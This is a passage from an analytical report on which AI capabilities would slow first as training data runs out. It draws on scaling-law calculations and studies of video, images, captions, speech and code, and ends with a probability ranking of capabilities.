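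The most promising substitution is ordinary video for robot recordings. Tong and colleagues trained a model to predict what a robot's camera would see after a given movement. Replacing half of a 100-billion-token robot navigation dataset with ordinary video produced better route planning than using the robot data alone. In another test, with 200 billion tokens, performance was already competitive when only 1% of the data came from robots.

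This suggests that developers need far fewer robot recordings for navigation than the size of a complete training set implies. The same may not be true for handling objects, because a moving camera shows how a scene changes as a robot turns but not how hard a gripper should squeeze an egg.

In a similar test, models trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures and 80 billion tokens of text, captioned images or video also beat a model trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. A shortage of specialized data may therefore matter less when general data is plentiful.

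### How much other modalities postpone the date for text

Two 2024 analyses from Epoch AI appear to disagree about whether images and video can relieve a shortage of text. In June, Villalobos and colleagues concluded that including them would not meaningfully change the forecast. In August, Epoch AI said that images, video and audio might triple the available data.

The difference is mainly in emphasis. At the growth rates used earlier for text, tripling the stock would delay exhaustion by only 1.3 years. Adding the June paper's own totals for images and video would make the stock about four times as large as web text alone, which would delay exhaustion by 1.7 years.

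At 22 tokens per image or second of video, the corrected counts of public images and video add 310 to 660 trillion tokens, nearly all from video. This shortens the delay in running out of data to 7 to 12 months.

These delays all assume that pictures and video improve a model as much as their equivalent in text tokens. Epoch AI states a similar condition in *AI in 2030*, that training on other modalities has to bring comparable gains in valuable capabilities. The blank-image experiment suggests that pictures barely improve general text prediction, so for that purpose they would hardly postpone the date. The June conclusion was therefore right about language ability, though the reason is limited transfer rather than a small supply. The August view fits better if the developer also wants a model that understands scenes or controls a robot.

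This evidence comes from small training runs. The largest model in the blank-image experiment used 3 billion parameters per token and trained on 325 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of Inkling's dataset. The experiment also didn't include video, so a larger model trained on film might still learn things that help it with text.

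## Which capabilities would slow first

A model can keep improving after its developer runs out of new data, but each increase in computation helps less than the one before. Some capabilities would slow sooner than others. A coding model can keep training by writing programs that a computer tests, whereas a speech model for a language with few speakers needs recordings of those speakers.

Speech in small languages and robots that handle objects will probably slow first, and software last. The order in between is much less certain.

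### Why progress slows before it stops

The formula introduced at the start splits the error that training can still remove into two terms, A/N^a and B/D^b, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of data. If the data is fixed, only the first term can shrink. Each doubling of N cuts that term by the same proportion, so each doubling removes less error than the one before.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated the constants by reading 240 training runs off a chart that DeepMind researchers had published:

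L = 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

Villalobos and colleagues used these constants to model a developer who has 300 trillion tokens and can't get more. The compute-optimal model for that dataset has 15 trillion parameters, by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The table shows the formula's results if the developer then enlarges the model without adding data. The last column gives the size of the compute-optimal run that would reach the same error with unlimited data.

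| Computation, relative to the starting run | Removable error left | Equivalent compute-optimal run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 70% | 7 |
| 100 | 57% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 51% | 46 |
| unlimited | 46% | 83 |

The first tenfold increase in computation gives about a sevenfold gain, so the developer would barely notice the shortage. The second gives a little over threefold and the third less than twofold. The limit of 83 agrees with the published estimate of up to a 100-fold gain. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that reaching that limit would take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, and that progress would continue, but more slowly, for three to six years. By the calculation above, 1,000 times as much computation yields only a 46-fold gain.

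The larger gains are doubtful. The DeepMind runs used models of up to about 16 billion parameters and at most 500 billion tokens, so the calculation extends the formula several hundredfold beyond both limits. It also assumes very large models trained on little data for their size, where the formula fits worst. Five of the original runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their errors were up to 70% higher than those of runs with similar computation. Besiroglu and colleagues left these five out of their main estimate and couldn't explain them. A developer with 300 trillion tokens would reach 0.4 tokens per parameter after enlarging the model 50-fold, so only the first tenfold step in the table is well within the range where the formula works.

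The plateau could also come sooner because the 300 trillion tokens include an allowance for repeating data, and repetition helps larger models less. The formula may also need changing. *Skaling* (2026) presents an alternative in which the benefit of a larger model depends on how much data it is trained on. In one set of experiments, this formula predicted larger models' results with about two-thirds less error.

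If the standard formula holds, the gain from enlarging a compute-optimal model depends on the exponents a and b, not on the size of the stock. With a small stock, ability would plateau at a lower level, but the developer could still get the same proportional gain from extra computation. The number of tokens left is therefore not enough to predict which capability slows first.

### Four questions to ask about a capability

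Villalobos and colleagues suggested identifying valuable skills and the data needed to teach them, but they didn't attempt it. Four questions help:

1. How much suitable data remains, compared with what developers already use?
2. Can a machine check the output, so that a model can generate its own training examples?
3. Does training on other, more plentiful data improve the capability?
4. How much does the capability still gain when the amount of data grows tenfold?

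Epoch AI proposed a similar test in *AI in 2030*. Under that test, specialist data is likely to be crucial when there is no reason to expect other data to help, and when collecting the specialist data takes special knowledge, skills or equipment.

None of these questions covers money. A company may pay to record what it can't download, so commercial demand also affects which shortages last.

### Why a small stock of code hasn't held software back

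The simplest prediction is that the capability with the least training data slows first. Code is a good test because the usable stock of public code is only about 1% as large as the stock of text on the indexed web, so coding ability should be among the first to stall.

People are using coding models much more. Merged pull requests on GitHub more than doubled in 2026, and AI agents opened a growing share of them. Anthropic says its models write most of the company's code.

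These figures measure use, not skill. Developers may also merge more code because the models are cheaper or because they review changes less carefully. Epoch AI treats wide use as strong evidence that a system is useful but weak evidence of when it could work without supervision. Still, such rapid growth would be surprising if a lack of data had already stopped coding models from improving.

With code, developers can use tests to turn a limited set of problems into a great deal of new training data, and a model can apply what it learns in one programming language to another. Both advantages have limits. *AI in 2030* notes that models perform better in some programming languages than in others, presumably because some have less public code. It suggests that developers could collect or generate more code in those languages, or let models look things up with search tools, which would make it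 less important for the training data to include that information.

AI progress in software would probably slow first on work that has few public examples and no good tests, such as designing a large system that people can maintain for years.

### What 100 billion images improved

The largest image dataset described earlier, from Google DeepMind, contains 100 billion pictures with text from public web pages, ten times as many as the largest dataset reported before it (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*). The researchers removed harmful images and personal information but didn't filter for quality or language.

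They then trained models to match pictures with text, using either the full set or a random sample of 1 billion or 10 billion pairs. Every model processed 100 billion examples, so a model with 10 billion pairs went through them ten times. Because each used the same amount of computation, any difference came from the number of distinct images. The table gives error rates for the largest model.

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
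|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the main object (ImageNet) | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Finding the caption for a picture (COCO) | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Locating photographs of household items (Dollar Street) | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Identifying the region a photograph comes from (GeoDE) | 54.6% | 47.6% | 44.7% |

The first two tests belong to a group of common benchmarks that mostly show Western subjects. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference across that group (p = 0.9), but it significantly improved results across the tests of cultural diversity, which include those in the last two rows (p = 0.002).

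The extra images also helped more with languages that are less common in the data. Tens of millions of people in India speak Telugu, but it accounts for 0.036% of the data, or 3.6 million pairs in the smaller set and 36 million in the larger one. Māori, at 0.001%, has only about a million pairs in the larger set.

A shortage of images would therefore affect rare subjects first. Another tenfold increase would require a trillion images, more than seven times the 136 billion that Google reportedly indexes. For common subjects, developers can make progress without new images, because longer training on repeated images improved results on every kind of test used.

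Filtering can make the shortage of rare subjects worse, because strict filters may discard the examples that are hardest to replace. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 5 billion English pairs whose text best matched the picture, their model did better on Western benchmarks but worse on cultural diversity.

The benefit for rare subjects may not carry over fully to other kinds of model. The study's models had at most about 600 million parameters, and they recognised images instead of generating them. When the team built some of them into a larger system that answers questions about pictures, the extra data brought no consistent gain.

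### How many examples a rare concept needs

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how the number of training examples affects performance on individual concepts. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as animals, objects and activities, appeared in five sets of captioned images, then compared the counts with the results of 34 models. The relationship was roughly

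score = c + m × log₁₀(number of examples)

where c and m are constants for each model and test. Suppose that going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures of a bird raises accuracy by five points. The next five points take another 90,000 pictures, and the five after that take 900,000.

The researchers tested whether the pattern arose because training sets with more pictures of a concept also contain more pictures that resemble the test questions. The pattern remained after they removed the 50 million closest matches from a set of 200 million, and it also appeared in a model trained on entirely synthetic data.

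They also found that the same concepts tend to be rare in all five datasets, even though the curators collected and filtered each dataset differently. Another general web crawl would therefore probably leave the same gaps.

Image generators have similar trouble with rare concepts. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) reports an experiment with 75 prompts in which generators combined two concepts in one picture more successfully when those concepts were common in the training data. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares pictures from four generators with natural ones and finds larger mismatches for rare concepts. Some rare concepts may also be harder to draw for other reasons, so these comparisons alone don't prove that more examples would fix the problem.

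*How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) looks for the smallest number of training images that lets a generator imitate a person or art style. If such thresholds exist, a modest number of additional images could greatly improve the imitation of a person or style just below the threshold, but add little for one already far above it.

Developers can also make better use of the rare pictures they have. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes training a model on a set of 400 million pairs while showing it rare concepts more often. The model beat a standard one on rare concepts after processing half as many examples, and did almost as well on common ones. Wang and colleagues got a similar result by raising each of seven uncommon languages to 1% of the training data. Some of the apparent shortage therefore comes from how developers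 sample their data.

### What captions leave out

Some information is rare because people seldom write it down, even when it is visible in the picture. Someone who posts a photograph of a cat and a dog is unlikely to mention which is on the left, or that there are no parrots. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) estimated that only 0.1% of captions in a collection of 2 billion web images describe where things are relative to one another. The share was also 0.1% for what is absent, 0.2% for what happens before or after, and 1.7% for counts.

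Researchers tested 32 versions of an open model trained on different amounts of this data. More data and larger models didn't help with position or time. They helped slightly with negation and somewhat more with counting, but matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't solve the problem either.

Asking for the missing information worked much better. The researchers had people describe the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With ordinary captioning instructions, 2% of the descriptions included a negation and 2% mentioned an event before or after the scene. When the instructions asked for these things, the shares rose to 52% and 44%.

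In a small training test, a model trained on 26,000 examples scored 54.4% on counting questions when 39% of the examples were about counting, and 50.7% when only 6.9% were. Several commercial models did far better on some of the tests, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 98.5% on spatial questions. Their developers haven't disclosed the training data, but the scores show that models can learn to answer such questions.

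A shortage of good image descriptions is easier to fix than a shortage of images, because a developer can pay people to write better descriptions of the images it already has.

### Applying the questions

**Speech in small languages** is short of training data. The 348 languages in the Omnilingual ASR Corpus have only about ten hours of transcribed speech each, and the recognition programs that could check synthetic recordings are weakest in the languages that need them most. Untranscribed recordings and related languages help with recognition, but less with accent and natural conversation. More recordings would probably bring large gains, but few companies have a commercial reason to collect them.

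The outlook for **robot control** differs between navigation and handling objects. For navigation, ordinary video can replace most robot recordings, at least in early experiments. Handling objects meets both of Epoch AI's conditions, because ordinary video doesn't record force and collecting the right data takes equipment. Simulators help only as far as their physics is accurate. However, robot companies have money to spend on the problem, and every working robot can record data.

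Only about 5,000 hours of public recordings are suitable for training **natural two-way conversation**. Software can measure pauses and interruptions, but not whether a conversation feels natural. Podcasts with artificially separated voices may add to this supply, but their value for training is unproven. Companies that already run voice services could record conversations on those services if users agree.

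**Music** is plentiful, but developers increasingly need licences for it. Generated songs already fool most listeners, so a shortage would be most noticeable in less common styles. Listeners' choices can partly replace automated checks, and Suno already trains on its users' preferences.

**Video generation** has a large stock of data, but YouTube controls much of it, and no reliable test exists for whether a generated scene obeys physics. General footage may also do little to help models with unusual events. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (2026) describes training models on simulated scenes in which some physical rules were up to 16 times as common as others. When given a video from which they could infer the rule that applied, the models favoured what they had learned in training over what the video showed.

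**Video understanding** is less exposed to a data shortage than video generation, because text improves a model's understanding of images and people can write questions and answers about existing footage. Answers about a simulated scene are also easy to check.

**Image generation** has plenty of data for common subjects. For rare ones, the studies above suggest that each further gain needs about ten times as many examples, which the public web can't supply.

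### A ranking

The ranking is for a developer that doesn't own a large video or social media platform. A capability "slows" when a lack of suitable data noticeably reduces the gain from extra computation. The percentages are judgements of how likely each capability is to be among the first three to slow, so they add up to 300%.

| Capability | Suitable data | Machine checking | Help from other data | Chance of being in the first three |
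|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech in small languages | very little | weak | moderate | 75% |
| Robots handling objects | very little | good only in simulation | uncertain | 70% |
| Natural two-way conversation | little | partial | possibly podcasts | 45% |
| Images of rare subjects | little per subject | weak | moderate | 35% |
| Music | plentiful but restricted | weak | little evidence | 30% |
| Video generation | plentiful but restricted | weak | some from images | 25% |
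| Video understanding | plentiful but restricted | moderate | good | 10% |
| Images of common subjects | plentiful | partial | moderate | 5% |
| Software | little, but easy to extend | strong | good | 5% |

Confidence is fairly high that the first two capabilities belong near the top of this ranking and software near the bottom. It is moderate for the position of two-way conversation and low for the order of the next three, where lawsuits could matter more than the amount of data. Robots rank second rather than first mainly because their makers can afford to collect more data.

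### The best case against this ranking

The smallest collections are also the easiest to enlarge. If performance depends on the logarithm of the amount of data, a tenfold increase helps a small collection about as much as a large one, but requires far less new data. Raising 348 languages from 10 to 100 hours each would take about 31,000 hours of recordings, a twentieth of the size of Granary. Increasing the public supply of two-way conversation from 5,000 to 50,000 hours would take 90,000 hours of people's time, or about 45 people working full-time for a year. A tenfold increase in photographs would require another 900 billion varied images, which nobody can buy.

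By this argument, capabilities that depend on the whole web would slow first, because developers have already collected so much of it. Performance on images of rare subjects would be the first to slow, while speech and conversation would keep improving as people recorded more.

A large company could easily pay for recordings of two-way conversation. Recordings of small languages would be harder to get, even though the total number of hours is modest, because each language needs its own speakers and transcribers, who can be hard to find. For robots, nobody knows how many hours would be enough, and recording the same few tasks ten times as often wouldn't capture the variety of real homes.

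Better training methods could also change the ranking. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of language performance falls about 2.5-fold (0.4 orders of magnitude) a year. Only part of that reduction comes from using data more efficiently, and the size of that part is unknown. If all of it did, it would offset the 2.4-fold yearly growth in text datasets. Methods that let models learn from fewer examples would help most where examples are scarce, so the capabilities at the top of the ranking might not slow first.

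### What would change the order

Several results would be good reasons to revise the ranking:

- If speech recognition in languages with about ten hours of transcripts improved as fast as in English, without new recordings, other data would be helping more than the ranking assumes. Small languages should then move down.
- If robots trained mostly on ordinary video or simulation could handle unfamiliar objects in real homes as well as robots trained on large sets of real recordings, robot handling should move down too.
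- If a dialogue model trained on separated podcast voices interrupted and paused as naturally as one trained on real two-channel recordings, the shortage of conversation data would largely disappear.
- If coding models kept improving on problems with tests but stopped improving on work that people have to judge, software of the second kind should move up.
- If YouTubers won their lawsuits over downloading, video generation would probably move into the first three for outside developers, but not for Google.
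- If showing rare images more often achieved as much as collecting ten times as many, images of rare subjects should move down.

Researchers could test the last of these now by training two models with the same amount of computation, one on 10 billion images with rare subjects shown more often and the other on 100 billion images without that adjustment. They could then compare the models on the tests of cultural diversity.
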